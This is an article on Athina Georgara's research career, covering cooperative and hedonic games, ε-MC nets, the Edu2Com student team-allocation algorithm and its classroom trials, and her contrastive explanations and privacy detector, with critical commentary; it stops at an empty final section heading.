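# Athina Georgara: career and research in Crete, Barcelona and Southampton

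## Education, posts and first research on coalitions

Athina Georgara is a Greek computer scientist who works on multiagent systems, in which several agents act and affect one another. An agent can be a person, a robot or a program that acts and has its own abilities or preferences. Her main subject is team formation, which means choosing which agents should work together, usually on a given task. She also studies explainable AI, which aims to give people reasons for a program's decisions. Since August 2024 she has been a research fellow at the University of Southampton in England. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a publicly funded research programme, pays for the post, according to *Dr Athina Georgara*, a profile on its website. The latest dated official record of her is a 2026 report, listed on her Southampton staff page, that she wrote with Gopal Ramchurn, Gina Neff and six others.

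The dates in the table are those that Georgara gives on her own website.

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 – September 2017 | Diploma in Electrical and Computer Engineering (an integrated master's degree) | Technical University of Crete, Chania |
| October 2017 – August 2019 | MSc in Electronic and Computer Engineering | Technical University of Crete, Chania |
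| September 2019 – December 2023 | Industrial doctorate in computer science | Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, with IIIA-CSIC and Enzyme Advising Group |
| September 2019 – March 2023 | AI consultant | Enzyme Advising Group, Barcelona |
| May 2023 – December 2023 | Software engineer | IIIA-CSIC, Barcelona |
| August 2024 – present | Research fellow | University of Southampton |

Sources give different dates for the end of Georgara's doctorate. The title page of her thesis is dated September 2023, her website gives December 2023, and *Athina Georgara*, a publication list on csauthors.net, puts the thesis under 2024. She lists no post for January to July 2024.

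### Supervisors and the industrial doctorate

Georgios Chalkiadakis, who works on cooperative games at the Technical University of Crete, supervised Georgara's master's thesis. She was also a teaching assistant on his courses in multiagent systems and artificial intelligence. In the acknowledgements of her doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Task Allocation for Human Teams* (2023), she thanks him for encouraging her to take a PhD and introducing her to Carles Sierra and Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar. Both work at IIIA-CSIC, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Spanish National Research Council, on the campus of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. They became her academic supervisors, and with them she moved from the theory of coalitions to the practical problem of assigning teams of people to tasks. Chalkiadakis continued to write papers with her and let her use one of his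 courses for an experiment in her doctorate.

A candidate for an industrial doctorate works at both a company and a university or research institute, with a supervisor at each. Georgara's company was Enzyme Advising Group, a consulting firm, where Luís Artiles Martínez supervised her and she worked as an AI consultant for three and a half years. The Generalitat de Catalunya, the Catalan government, gave her an industrial PhD scholarship (reference 2019DI17), and three European projects (AI4EU, Yoma OR and VALAWAI) also supported the research. IIIA-CSIC names only Enzyme as the funder in an event biography from her student years, but Streviniotis, Georgara and Chalkiadakis (2021) credit both Enzyme and the scholarship in the funding note of a paper from the period, *A Succinct Representation Scheme for Cooperative Games under Uncertainty*.

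In Southampton she joined the team of Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, her co-author on the 2026 report.

### Cooperative games and hedonic games

Her first research, in Crete, was on coalitions, which are groups of agents that act together. Cooperative game theory studies which coalitions form and how their members share what they earn. In the most common model, a cooperative game consists of a set *N* of agents and a function *v* that assigns to every subset *S* of *N* the amount *v*(*S*) that its members can earn together. If two agents earn 1 each alone and 3 as a pair, the pair has a surplus of 1 to divide.

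A hedonic game has no earnings to divide. Each agent ranks the coalitions that it could belong to, and it cares only about who else is in its own coalition. The model goes back to a 1980 paper by the economists Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg. Take three students, Anna, Ben and Chris, who can study alone, in a pair or all together. Their preferences, from best to worst, might run as follows:

- Anna: {Anna, Ben}, then {Anna, Ben, Chris}, then {Anna}, then {Anna, Chris}
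- Ben: {Anna, Ben}, then {Anna, Ben, Chris}, then {Ben, Chris}, then {Ben}
- Chris: {Anna, Ben, Chris}, then {Ben, Chris}, then {Anna, Chris}, then {Chris}

Suppose Anna and Ben pair up and Chris studies alone. This is Chris's worst outcome, but he can't change it, because Anna and Ben both have their first choice and neither will leave the pair to join him. The arrangement is stable, meaning that no group of agents would all gain by breaking away. If all three studied together, Anna and Ben would leave to study as a pair.

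Working this out requires knowing all three lists, and in practice nobody provides them. In her master's thesis, *Hedonic games in the real world*, Georgara (2019) starts by criticizing cooperative game theory for regularly adopting assumptions that fail in everyday settings. She drops the assumptions that everyone's preferences are completely known and that agents care only about their own coalition.

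### Learning hidden preferences from past coalitions

Georgara, Ntiniakou and Chalkiadakis (2018) had already addressed the first of these assumptions the year before, in the conference paper *Learning Hedonic Games via Probabilistic Topic Modeling*. They supposed that an observer sees a small number of coalitions and how each turned out, and has to infer the preferences behind them. They considered only dichotomous preferences, under which an agent finds each coalition either acceptable or unacceptable. If one cuts Anna's list in the middle, she accepts every coalition that includes Ben and rejects the rest. Her list then reduces to one logical condition, "Ben is in", and the observer tries to learn conditions of this kind.

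The tool comes from text analysis. A topic model searches a collection of documents for topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. A sports topic, for instance, would give high probability to "match" and "referee". The best-known topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), assumes that each document has its own mix of topics, and that each word is produced by drawing a topic from that mix and then drawing a word from that topic. Only the words are observed, so the algorithm infers the topics and mixes that probably produced them. The exact calculation is intractable, so in practice LDA approximates it. Georgara and her co-authors used an online version, which updates its topics batch by batch as new documents arrive.

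Applying this to coalitions requires turning each coalition into a document. In the 2018 paper, as Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling*, the words of a document are the identifiers of the agents in the coalition, plus a label, "gain" or "loss", for how the coalition fared. As a small example, suppose that every observed coalition includes Anna and that the label records whether it suited her. The four possible documents are then "Anna Ben gain", "Anna Ben Chris gain", "Anna Chris loss" and "Anna loss". "Ben" never occurs without "gain", so a topic should emerge that gives both words high probability, and from it one can infer that Anna wants to work with Ben. "Chris" occurs once with each label, which gives no evidence of whether she wants to work with Chris.

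In documents this short, a word that occurs only once or twice can mislead the algorithm, so the method in the 2018 paper repeats the agents' words and the label within each document.

Georgara's research on hedonic games built partly on *Overlapping Coalition Formation via Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (Mamakos and Chalkiadakis, 2018), which had used topic models for agents that divide their resources among several coalitions at once. Mamakos shared his code with Georgara's group. In that scheme, a game with *n* agents needs a vocabulary of *n* + 2 words, one for each agent, one for gains and one for losses. An agent's word appears once for each unit of resource the agent contributed. The hedonic version drops the amounts and keeps only who was in the coalition and whether the result was positive or negative.

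To test the method, Georgara and her co-authors simulated games of low and high complexity, repeated the learning on each game and varied the number of topics. They classed the learned topics as valid, invalid or insignificant, and concluded that the method was effective. More topics let the algorithm pick up more pieces of an agent's condition, but also require more computation. The games were artificial and their data contained no randomness, whereas people's reports of how well they worked together are bound to be noisy.

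Sliwinski and Zick had already tried to learn hedonic games from samples in *Learning Hedonic Games* (2017). They used PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which seeks a mathematical guarantee that, given enough samples, the learner's answer is very likely to be nearly right. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) credits them with bringing that framework to hedonic games and traces the work that followed, including a 2021 study of noisy preferences by Trivedi and Hemachandra. The topic-model method is supported by simulations rather than such a guarantee, but it has the advantage of needing only a record of who was in the coalition and whether things went well or badly.

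### Preferences over whole partitions

In a hedonic game, when Anna from the example studies alone, she is indifferent to whether Ben and Chris study together. But if the three are competing for a prize, she may well prefer that Ben and Chris stay apart. In *Extracting Hidden Preferences over Partitions in Hedonic Cooperative Games*, Georgara, Troullinos and Chalkiadakis (2019) defined the hedonic game in partition function form, which allows for such preferences. Agents in this model have preferences over partitions, which are complete divisions of all the agents into coalitions.

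The extra realism means agents have more options to rank, especially in larger groups. With three agents, Anna has five partitions to rank instead of four coalitions, but with ten she has 115,975 instead of 512. It helps if preferences have some structure, and the 2019 paper extends several well-studied classes of hedonic game to the new form. In the additive class, an agent assigns a value to every other agent and adds these values up. Three other familiar classes use the highest, lowest or average value instead of the sum. Researchers continue to study learning in the ordinary additive class. In *Online Learning of Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, a learner divides the agents into coalitions in each round and sees their preferences only afterwards.

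The 2019 paper also used supervised models, which learn from examples with the answers attached, whereas LDA is unsupervised and looks for patterns without target answers. Georgara, Troullinos and Chalkiadakis compared linear regression, linear regression on transformed inputs, and a feed-forward neural network. They reported that the approach could approximate the hidden preferences effectively. They had to devise a metric for this problem, so the scores cannot be compared directly with the topic-model results of the year before. The paper won the Best Student Paper award at the 12th International Conference on Knowledge Science, Engineering and Management, according to the Technical University of Crete's *Best Student Paper award at KSEM-2019*. Georgara was then a master's student and Dimitrios Troullinos an undergraduate.

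Another part of her master's thesis became a paper after she moved to Barcelona. In *Hedonic utility games*, Georgara and Chalkiadakis (2020) brought earnings back into the model, so that agents care about both their coalition partners and their pay. Anna might then put up with Chris if the money were good enough. Such a game needs a new definition of stability, and theirs combines two standard conditions. Individual rationality means that no agent does worse than it would alone, and individual stability means that no agent can move to a coalition that it prefers and whose members would accept it. They also proposed a model that sorts hedonic preferences into three categories, rather than the two in the 2018 paper, and used it to derive a probability bound for discarding coalitions early. This saves work in a computationally demanding later step, the search for payments under which no agent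 can credibly demand part of another's share.

### Shorter descriptions of large games: ε-MC nets

A cooperative game gives a value to every coalition of agents, and 300 agents can form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ coalitions, too many to list even if every value is known. In 2005 Samuel Ieong and Yoav Shoham proposed the marginal contribution net, or MC net, which describes a game by rules instead. The rule "1 and 4 → 7" adds 7 to the value of any coalition that contains agents 1 and 4. A rule can also require that some agent be absent. A coalition's value is the sum of the values of the rules that apply to it. MC nets can express any cooperative game, but a game with 300 agents may still need a great many rules, since the agents form 44,850 pairs alone.

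Streviniotis, Georgara and Chalkiadakis, in *ε−MC nets* (2022), shorten the list further by giving up some accuracy. They argue that the values in a large open system are only estimates anyway, so a small additional error is acceptable in exchange for a much shorter description. The user sets the size of that error, ε. Two rules may merge if they share an agent and their values differ by at most ε, and the merged rule takes the average of the two values. Another rule may join if it includes the shared agent, its value is within ε of the current average, and the new average stays within ε of the smallest and largest values merged so far.

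The 2021 forerunner of the paper has a small example, with ε = 1 and five rules:

- 1 and 2 → 5
- 3 and 4 → 6
- 1 and 4 → 7
- 3 and 2 → 16
- 4 and 5 → 7

The second and third rules share agent 4 and differ by exactly 1, so they merge into "4 with either 1 or 3 → 6.5". The fifth rule also contains agent 4, and its value of 7 is only 0.5 away from 6.5. The average of 6, 7 and 7 is about 6.67, which lies within 1 of both 6 and 7, so this rule joins too. The first and fourth find no partner, because every rule that shares an agent with them has a value too far off. Three rules remain:

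- 1 and 2 → 5
- 3 and 2 → 16
- 4 with any of 1, 3 or 5 → 6.67

Under the original rules, the coalition of agents 1, 3 and 4 is worth 6 + 7 = 13. Under the shorter set, the last rule applies twice, once for agent 1 and once for agent 3, which gives about 13.33.

The merging conditions keep the average within ε of the smallest and largest values in the group, so no original rule's value shifts by more than ε. Errors can add up across rules, however. If ten rules apply to a coalition, its value may be off by as much as 10ε. A similar bound holds for the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a coalition's value fairly, which gives each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join. When a rule requires *m* named agents to all be present, they share its value equally, so the rule adds at most ε/*m* to the error in any one agent's share.

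Streviniotis and colleagues tested the method on synthetic games with up to 300 agents, in which each rule covered a pair of agents and had a random value between 1 and 200. With 300 agents, 44,850 rules and ε = 2, the method removed 66.5% of the rules, which leaves about 15,000. With ε = 8 it removed 85.1%. The first result is more impressive, because an error of 2 is small on a scale of 200. The compression works best with many rules, because each rule has more candidates to merge with.

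A second version of the algorithm also merges rules whose agents are only similar. In a rescue mission, for example, all the firefighters could count as equivalent. The test used a ridesharing scenario. Its payments came from an algorithm that Chalkiadakis and Ramchurn had published with two colleagues in 2017, well before Georgara went to Southampton. Two agents counted as equivalent if their payments across sampled rides correlated almost perfectly. With 300 agents and ε = 2, the reduction rose from about 66.5% to 81.45%.

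This version also produces values for pairs that nobody has observed, by assuming that an agent will get on with a stranger as its equivalents do. In one setting with 400 agents, about 81% of the pairs in the final description had never been observed. This figure does not measure whether their values are right, and Streviniotis and colleagues acknowledge that the error guarantees no longer hold once the algorithm extrapolates in this way. The accuracy of these values depends heavily on how well one can tell which agents are alike. For future work, they suggest learning which agents are alike from the agents' behaviour or preferences, and for preferences they cite the 2019 paper by Georgara, Troullinos and Chalkiadakis.

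## Assigning student teams to tasks: the doctorate in Barcelona

In Barcelona, Georgara turned from hedonic games, in which agents choose their own coalitions, to a problem in which someone else divides them into teams. A school has a list of internships, each with room for a small team, and a teacher has to assign students to them. Each internship gets at most one team, and no student can be in two teams. In her doctoral thesis, Georgara calls this the non-overlapping many teams to many tasks allocation problem.

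Her colleagues had already solved a simpler version of the problem with Eduteams, a free system from IIIA-CSIC that divides a class into teams of equal size that all do the same task. Carles Sierra, one of her supervisors, reports in AIhub's *Team formation techniques in education* (2021) that teams formed by Eduteams performed up to 25% better than teams formed by teachers. In 2018, Präntare and Heintz published an exact method for teams with different tasks, but it depends on brute-force search and can't handle large groups. In 2019, Czarnecki and Dutta used a hedonic game to assign robots to tasks, looking for a stable allocation, meaning one that no robot has an incentive to leave. Their model always has one because each robot's preferences depend only on its task. Students also care about their teammates, so a stable allocation may not exist for them.

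### The problem and its size

An allocation gives each task a team of exactly the size it needs, and no agent joins more than one team. The aim is to find the allocation with the largest product of the teams' "collegiality" scores, which measure how well each team suits its task and its own members. Georgara multiplies the scores rather than adding them because a teacher can't accept one excellent team at the expense of the rest. Two teams that score 0.5 each have a product of 0.25. If they score 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is the same but the product is only 0.09.

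When *n* students exactly fill the teams, the number of possible allocations is *n*! divided by the product of the factorials of the team sizes. Four students and two tasks for pairs allow 24/(2 × 2) = 6 allocations. Twelve students and four tasks for teams of three allow 369,600, and a hundred students and fifty tasks for pairs allow about 8 × 10¹⁴².

Georgara classes the problem as NP-complete. Strictly, the term applies to the yes-or-no question of whether any allocation reaches a given score. Anyone can check a proposed allocation quickly, but no known method always finds one that reaches the score, if one exists, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Such a method would also solve every other problem in the class NP. Her proof turns each possible team into a bid in an NP-complete auction problem. This shows that the allocation problem is no harder than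 the auction problem, but a proof of hardness has to translate a problem already known to be hard into the allocation problem. The conclusion still holds if teams can have arbitrary scores, because matching pairs of students to tasks then includes three-dimensional matching, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972.

### Scoring a team

Collegiality is a weighted sum of four scores, and the user sets the weights. The most elaborate of the four is competence affinity, which measures how well the members' skills cover those the task requires. Most earlier algorithms accepted only exact matches. Georgara gives partial credit for related skills, using ESCO, a European classification that arranges thousands of skills in a hierarchy from broad to specific. The similarity of two different skills is

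sim = *e*^(−*λl*) × tanh(*κh*)

where *l* is the number of steps between them in the hierarchy, *h* is the depth of their closest common ancestor, and *λ* and *κ* are constants that the user sets. Two skills are more alike if they are close together and if their common ancestor is itself specific. An identical skill always scores 1.

Suppose an internship requires risk analysis, and Anna's nearest skill is analysing business operations. The two skills are two steps apart, with a common ancestor at depth 3. With *λ* = 0.3 and *κ* = 0.4, their similarity is *e*^(−0.6) × tanh(1.2), or about 0.46. If Anna's level in her own skill is 0.8, her coverage of risk analysis is 0.8 × 0.46, or about 0.37. With the constants used in Georgara's experiments (*λ* = 0.75, *κ* = 0.35), the similarity is only 0.17.

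Each required skill also has an importance between 0 and 1. Anna's contribution for a skill is the larger of her coverage and 1 minus the importance. If risk analysis has importance 0.9, she contributes 0.37, but if it has importance 0.3, she contributes 0.7, so a gap in a minor skill matters little. The team's affinity is the product of all its members' contributions. Before that is calculated, a small optimisation assigns responsibility for the skills, giving each member at least one and no more than an even share, rounded up. A task also specifies a minimum level for each skill, but the affinity formula doesn't use it.

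Motivation measures how much the members want the task. Each student rates the tasks from 1 to 5, and the team's score is the geometric mean of its members' ratings for the task, divided by 5. One reluctant member lowers the score sharply. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 give 0.58, while an ordinary average would give 0.73. Social cohesion applies the same idea to how much the members like their team.

The remaining score, congeniality, is based on personality and gender. It uses a formula by Ewa Andrejczuk, which follows rules that Douglass Wilde developed from student teams at Stanford. A team scores well if its members differ in how they take in information (sensing or intuition) and how they decide (thinking or feeling). A team gets extra points for having an introvert, for having an extrovert of the "thinking" and "judging" types, and for gender balance. Andrejczuk's formula assumed two genders,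 and Georgara replaced that part with one that allows any number.

These personality categories come from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into sixteen types. Georgara describes it as "well-received", but many personality psychologists reject it. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa found in 1989 that people's scores don't fall into distinct types, and David Pittenger's 1993 review reported that up to half of those who retake the test after a few weeks get a different type. The congeniality formula avoids part of this problem by placing people on scales from −1 to 1, and the trials used Wilde's own questionnaire. Myers-Briggs also has no scale for emotional stability, although two of the studies that Georgara herself summarizes found that emotional stability and agreeableness matter most for teamwork.

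### Two ways to solve it

The exact method is an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and whole-number variables. Each combination of a task and a possible team of the right size has a variable, which is 1 if that team gets that task and 0 otherwise. The constraints allow at most one team per task and one task per student. The objective has to be a sum, so Georgara uses logarithms to convert it from a product. She first adds 1 to each score because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

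The new objective can rank allocations differently from the old one, although Georgara treats the two as equivalent. For example, the teams in one allocation might score 0.4 and 0.4, and those in another 0.9 and 0.1. The original product is larger for the balanced allocation (0.16 against 0.09), but adding 1 to each score makes the product larger for the unbalanced one (2.09 against 1.96). So the "optimal" solver can choose the kind of unbalanced allocation that the product was supposed to prevent.

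The number of variables is the practical obstacle. With 100 students and 50 tasks, assigning pairs takes 247,500 variables and assigning teams of three takes about 8 million. CPLEX, IBM's commercial optimisation solver, ran out of memory at around 800,000 variables.

Edu2Com, the alternative, is an anytime algorithm: one can stop it at any moment and get a usable answer, which improves with more time. It builds a first allocation as follows:

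1. It rates each task by how hard it is to staff. For every required skill, it adds up the squared distances between the students' coverage and full coverage, and it gives important skills more weight.
2. It takes the hardest task first, so that easier tasks don't use up the few students who could do it.
3. For that task, it picks the available student who best covers the most important skill, then the one who best covers the next skill, and so on until the team is full. Then it moves on to the next task.

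To improve this allocation, Edu2Com picks two tasks at random and tries every way of redistributing their members. For two teams of three, there are only 20 ways. It also tries exchanging a member for a student without a team, and keeps the change if the overall score rises. After every 50 rounds, it tries swapping individual students between any two teams until it finds an improvement. In the experiments, it stopped after two full cycles without progress. This procedure can get stuck at an allocation that no such exchange improves, even if a better one exists.

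On small problems, at least, Edu2Com did not get stuck on a suboptimal solution. Georgara generated 60 artificial problems with 10, 15 or 20 tasks and roughly 25 to 50 students, and scored teams on competence alone. Edu2Com matched CPLEX's solution in all 60. For the largest problems it took an average of 634 seconds against 1,900 for CPLEX, which spent most of its time building the program. For the smallest, it reached the best solution after about 50 seconds but ran for 125, since it cannot detect that a solution is optimal. The test conditions were favourable, because for each task Georgara generated enough students with the required skills or close variants of them.

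### Trials with teachers and students

Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, supplied the profiles of 100 former students and 50 internships. A teacher with experience of such placements matched them by hand in about a working week. Edu2Com took under an hour and three quarters. Eight other experts then rated the teacher's teams, Edu2Com's teams and a random set, without knowing which was which. Georgara compared the three methods on each internship. Edu2Com ranked first outright in 16 of the 50, the teacher in 10 and the random allocation in 3. Most of the rest were ties, and Edu2Com shared first place in 15 of them.

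However, the teacher had left 13 internships without a team, and each of these counted as worse than a poor team. Those 13 could account for Edu2Com's entire lead of six outright wins. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm saves a lot of work and fills internships that a person leaves unfilled. It provides only weak support for the claim that the algorithm's teams are better for internships where the teacher also assigned a team, especially since only one teacher took part.

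At the Technical University of Crete in 2021–22, 118 undergraduates on an information systems course worked in 28 teams on a semester project. Edu2Com chose half the teams. The other half followed a method common among teachers, which combines one strong student, one weak student and two or three average ones. Neither the students nor the assistant who marked the projects knew which method had produced which team.

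| Result (mark out of 10) | Edu2Com | Teachers' method |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding (8 or more) | 3 | 0 |
| Good (6 to 8) | 7 | 7 |
| Pass (5 to 6) | 0 | 3 |
| Fail (under 5) | 2 | 3 |
| Dropped out | 2 | 1 |

Georgara concludes that Edu2Com's teams did better. However, ten of 14 teams passed under each method, so the difference lies in the three outstanding marks, which all went to Edu2Com teams. If the method made no difference, this would still happen one time in nine. Teams with higher collegiality tended to get higher marks, but with 28 teams and four scores in the sum, one can't tell which score was responsible.

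The last trial, at EADA Business School in Barcelona in 2022–23, examined collegiality and performance more closely, using a two-day group activity with 164 master's students. Every team did well, with marks between 7.3 and 9.6, which Georgara rescaled to 5–10 for the analysis. Converted back to the original scale, the nine random teams got between 7.3 and about 8.5, and the Edu2Com teams between about 7.8 and 9.4. The Edu2Com teams also had higher collegiality. Eight teams that had already studied together all year did slightly better than the Edu2Com teams, and better than their collegiality alone would predict. Georgara attributes this to their experience of working together.

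These results are encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect. Only the finance, hospitality and marketing students took part in a direct trial of Edu2Com against random teams, with nine teams on each side. The other Edu2Com teams in the analysis came from the management programme, where flu kept four of the twelve teams from taking part. More than half of the students expressed no preference between the tasks, so motivation hardly affected the scores, and the school collected no preferences about teammates, so in practice the trial tested competence and personality. Georgara notes that higher collegiality may add little when students are able or tasks are easy.

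### From the algorithm to a school service

The Trento data came from AI4EU, a European project with 80 partners that ran from 2019 to 2021. One of its products was a prototype for Italy's school-work alternation scheme, under which about 1.5 million pupils aged 15 to 19 must spend time in workplaces. *The AI4Citizen pilot* (Georgara, Kazhamiakin and colleagues, 2023) describes three tools used in sequence. The first extracts skills from students' CVs and companies' offers and translates them into ESCO terms, the second is a chatbot that helps students choose internships, and the third, Edu2Com, forms the teams. Assigning teams was new, since the existing scheme places students individually.

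In a usability test with 55 students from three classes, a fault prevented 10% of the first class from finishing. The rest of that class needed less than half an hour and were reasonably satisfied. Their main complaint was that the chatbot guided them too much. Georgara and colleagues judge the system ready for real-world use, but the evidence for Edu2Com's part in it comes from the profiles of past students. A trial with current pupils would also show whether they accept their placements. In the paper's imagined example, a pupil called Ludovica badly wants her first choice, but giving it to her would make five teams worse. Her teacher follows the algorithm and has to explain the decision to her.

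From June 2022 to the end of 2023, Georgara also worked on Yoma OR, which, according to her website, supports African countries in helping young people turn learning into earning. Two of her later papers are also about education. *Exploiting Peer Trust and Semantic Similarities in the Assignment Assessment Process*, which she presented at a European multiagent systems conference in 2024, deals with marking assignments rather than forming teams. *Optimising team dynamics* (Georgara, Santolini and colleagues, 2025) studies how AI affects participants' experience and results in challenge-based learning, where coached teams develop prototype solutions to real-world problems. According to *AI-enhanced team formation in challenge-based learning* (2025), a master's thesis from the University of Geneva, how well teammates get on matters a great deal in such courses.

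### Student teams in 2026

Edu2Com treats a student's wish to work with a friend as one part of a score, so it will separate two friends if doing so raises the total. In *Two-Stage Student Team Formation in Practice*, Sun, Deng and Papageorgiou (2026) instead began with the nominations of 238 engineering students at Queen Mary University of London. They first turned these into fixed groups of two or three, then paired the groups into teams with similar average grades. Of the students who made valid nominations, 80.4% got at least one teammate they had asked for. The differences between teams' average grades were about a third or less of what random assignment would produce. The computation took three to five seconds for each cohort of 119 students.

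Sun and colleagues also tested a method that, like Edu2Com, weighs all the criteria at once. It beat their own method on overall satisfaction and balance only when it searched ten times as much, and it rarely gave students both of the teammates they had named. Sun and colleagues were solving an easier problem than Georgara, however, because they didn't match teams to different tasks or skills. They also measured the make-up of the teams and the number of complaints but not the quality of the work, which Georgara's trials examined with small samples.

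One study they review found little evidence linking any definition of fairness to how well groups perform. It recommends methods that always give the same result and that a teacher can explain. Edu2Com makes random choices as it searches, so two runs on the same class can produce different teams, and a student may reasonably ask why she was put in hers.

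## Explaining why a team was chosen, and protecting privacy

Georgara argues in her thesis that students who hand over personal data, such as their skills, personality and preferences, are entitled to know how the program used the data and why it chose their teams. She adds that people who don't see why a team suits them may not accept a place in it. Teachers also need an explanation, to be sure that the teams serve the students' interests.

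On the law, Georgara cites Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, who argued in 2017 that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, creates a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disputed this that year. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case that people can demand an explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach a decision about them. The rule covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it probably doesn't extend to class projects whose teams a teacher approves, though Georgara's moral and practical arguments still apply there.

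### Comparing the teams with an alternative

Georgara's explanations are contrastive, which means that they answer the question "why this and not that?" She follows the computer scientist Tim Miller, whose review of research in the social sciences found that people usually want explanations of this kind. She first published the method with Rodríguez-Aguilar and Sierra in a 2022 conference paper, *Building Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Agent Team Formation*. It has five steps:

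1. A team formation program produces an allocation.
2. The user picks one of 13 types of question. Six are about tasks ("Why is Bob on this project?") and seven are about teammates ("Why are Bob and Beth not in the same team?").
3. The explainer turns the question into a constraint. If the user asks why something happened, the constraint forbids it, and if she asks why something didn't happen, the constraint requires it.
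4. The program solves the problem again under this constraint.
5. The explainer compares the two allocations and puts the differences into a ready-made sentence.

Some questions require several new solutions. For example, to explain why a team of four was formed, the explainer separates each of the six possible pairs of members in turn.

In the thesis's main example, a professor has 20 students and five projects for teams of four. The program puts Bob on Pathfinder, a project about exploring unknown planets in a simulation, with Alex, Ann and Beth. The professor asks why, so the explainer bars Bob from Pathfinder and runs the program again. Bob moves to the Energy project, and four other students move as well. Beth and William go to Chess, while Daniel and Fedra leave Chess for Pathfinder. The Sudoku and Trading teams stay the same. The scores change as follows:

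| | Skills | Personality | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.67 → 0.44 | – | 0.90 → 0.75 |
| Pathfinder team | 0.83 → 0.33 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.80 → 0.72 |
| Chess team | 0.87 → 0.60 | 0.72 → 0.28 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Energy team | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Product for all five teams | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.18 → 0.06 | 0.15 → 0.13 |

The explainer produces three answers from these figures. The individual view is that Bob would have to join Energy, for which he is less skilled. The local view, which covers each task, is that 40% of the tasks would go to less skilled teams and 20% to less compatible ones, with no change for the other 40%. The global view is that the whole allocation would be 70.92% less skilled, 69.61% less diverse in personality and 13.16% less satisfying.

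The local answer breaks Georgara's own rule, which is to report the score that changes most for each task. For Chess that score is personality, which falls by 61%, so the answer should be that 20% of the tasks would go to less skilled teams and 40% to less compatible ones. The global answer follows the rules but is misleading, because a professor who reads "70.92% less skilled" will probably imagine a much larger drop in skill than there is. The product of five skill scores falls by 70.92%, but the average team's skill score falls only from 0.81 to 0.67, or about 18%.

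### Are the explanations easy to understand?

Georgara tested the explainer on 20 artificial problems, each with ten tasks and about 26 people. She used CPLEX to form the teams, then challenged each allocation with one question of each type, 260 in all. She assessed quality by calculating three measures, and no students or teachers took part in the test.

One measure counts the features that an explanation cites in favour of the original teams, on the principle that simpler explanations are better. Individual answers cited between 0.6 and 1.6 features on average, and global answers between 2.7 and 3.35. The experiment used only three features (skills, personality and preferences), so an average above three is puzzling. Perhaps the count also includes the overall score.

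In this evaluation, precision is the share of people, tasks or features for which the alternative is worse. It was between 67.5% and 84% for global answers, but ranged from 17% to 91% for individual answers. The low figures are understandable because the program looks for the best result for the whole class, so the person who asks might be just as well off, or better off, under the alternative. Precision was lowest for the question of why one person is in a team instead of another. A truthful answer to that question will often have to appeal to the interests of the rest of the class.

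The claim that the explanations require only a high-school reading level rests on the Gunning Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

index = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

Georgara reports an average for each type of question and each view. Of these 39 averages, 36 are at or below 12, the level of the last year of high school. The highest, 14.6, is again for individual answers about why one person is in a team instead of another, a question students are especially likely to ask. The index measures only the length of words and sentences, so it can't detect a problem like the misleading 70.92%. Only a trial with readers could show whether students understand or accept the explanations.

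### What an explanation can reveal

Explaining why a team was chosen usually means using data about its members, some of it private. In 2020, Sarit Kraus and colleagues named privacy as one of the main difficulties in explaining decisions that involve many agents. Georgara, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Sierra responded with a privacy detector, published in 2022 and also included in the thesis.

Georgara illustrates it with a teacher called Renatta, who needs to divide six students into pairs for three projects on local history. The program pairs Beth with Jack, and Beth asks why she isn't with Alex. The explainer's answer is that pairing her with Alex would make her team less diverse in personality. Beth knows her own personality type, so if she takes the answer to mean that Alex has the same type, she now knows his too.

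The detector works through this reasoning before Beth sees the answer. It starts from her own profile, the project descriptions and the published teams, all of which she knows, and assigns probabilities to everything else. There are sixteen personality types, so if Beth knows nothing about Alex, each type has a probability of 1/16. The detector then applies if-then rules. If a team compares badly on diversity, it is not diverse, and if a pair is not diverse, its two members have the same type. The probability that Alex shares Beth's type therefore rises from 1/16 to 1. Beth can also infer that Jack's type differs from hers, so the other fifteen types each have a probability of 1/15.

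A privacy breach occurs if a belief about someone's private information starts at or below a threshold and ends above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the explanation violates Alex's privacy but not Jack's. Students can set their own thresholds, and if they are likely to share explanations, the detector can repeat the calculation for everyone else in the class. When it finds a breach, the explainer has to find another answer or refuse to give one. Georgara leaves producing a safer explanation to future work.

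Modelling what the reader can infer is a good idea, since deleting names from Beth's explanation would not have protected Alex. But the rules are crude. The personality score that Georgara uses to form teams is continuous, so a pair can be less diverse without having the same type, and the detector may block harmless explanations. It can also miss harmful ones. If Beth initially thinks it 60% likely that Alex shares her type, an explanation that makes her certain doesn't count as a breach, because her belief was already above the threshold.

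The detector can also miss negative facts that a student wants to keep private. The private facts in the example are positive statements, such as "Alex wants to work with Beth". If an explanation reveals that he does not, the probability of that statement falls to zero and never crosses the threshold, although Alex may well want to keep this to himself. Adding negative statements to the list of private facts would fix this. Refusals are harder to deal with because a refusal can itself be a clue, as Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim showed for database queries in 2005. Georgara supports the detector with worked examples rather than an experiment, so it is not known how often these problems would arise in a real class.

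### Does the method work with any algorithm?

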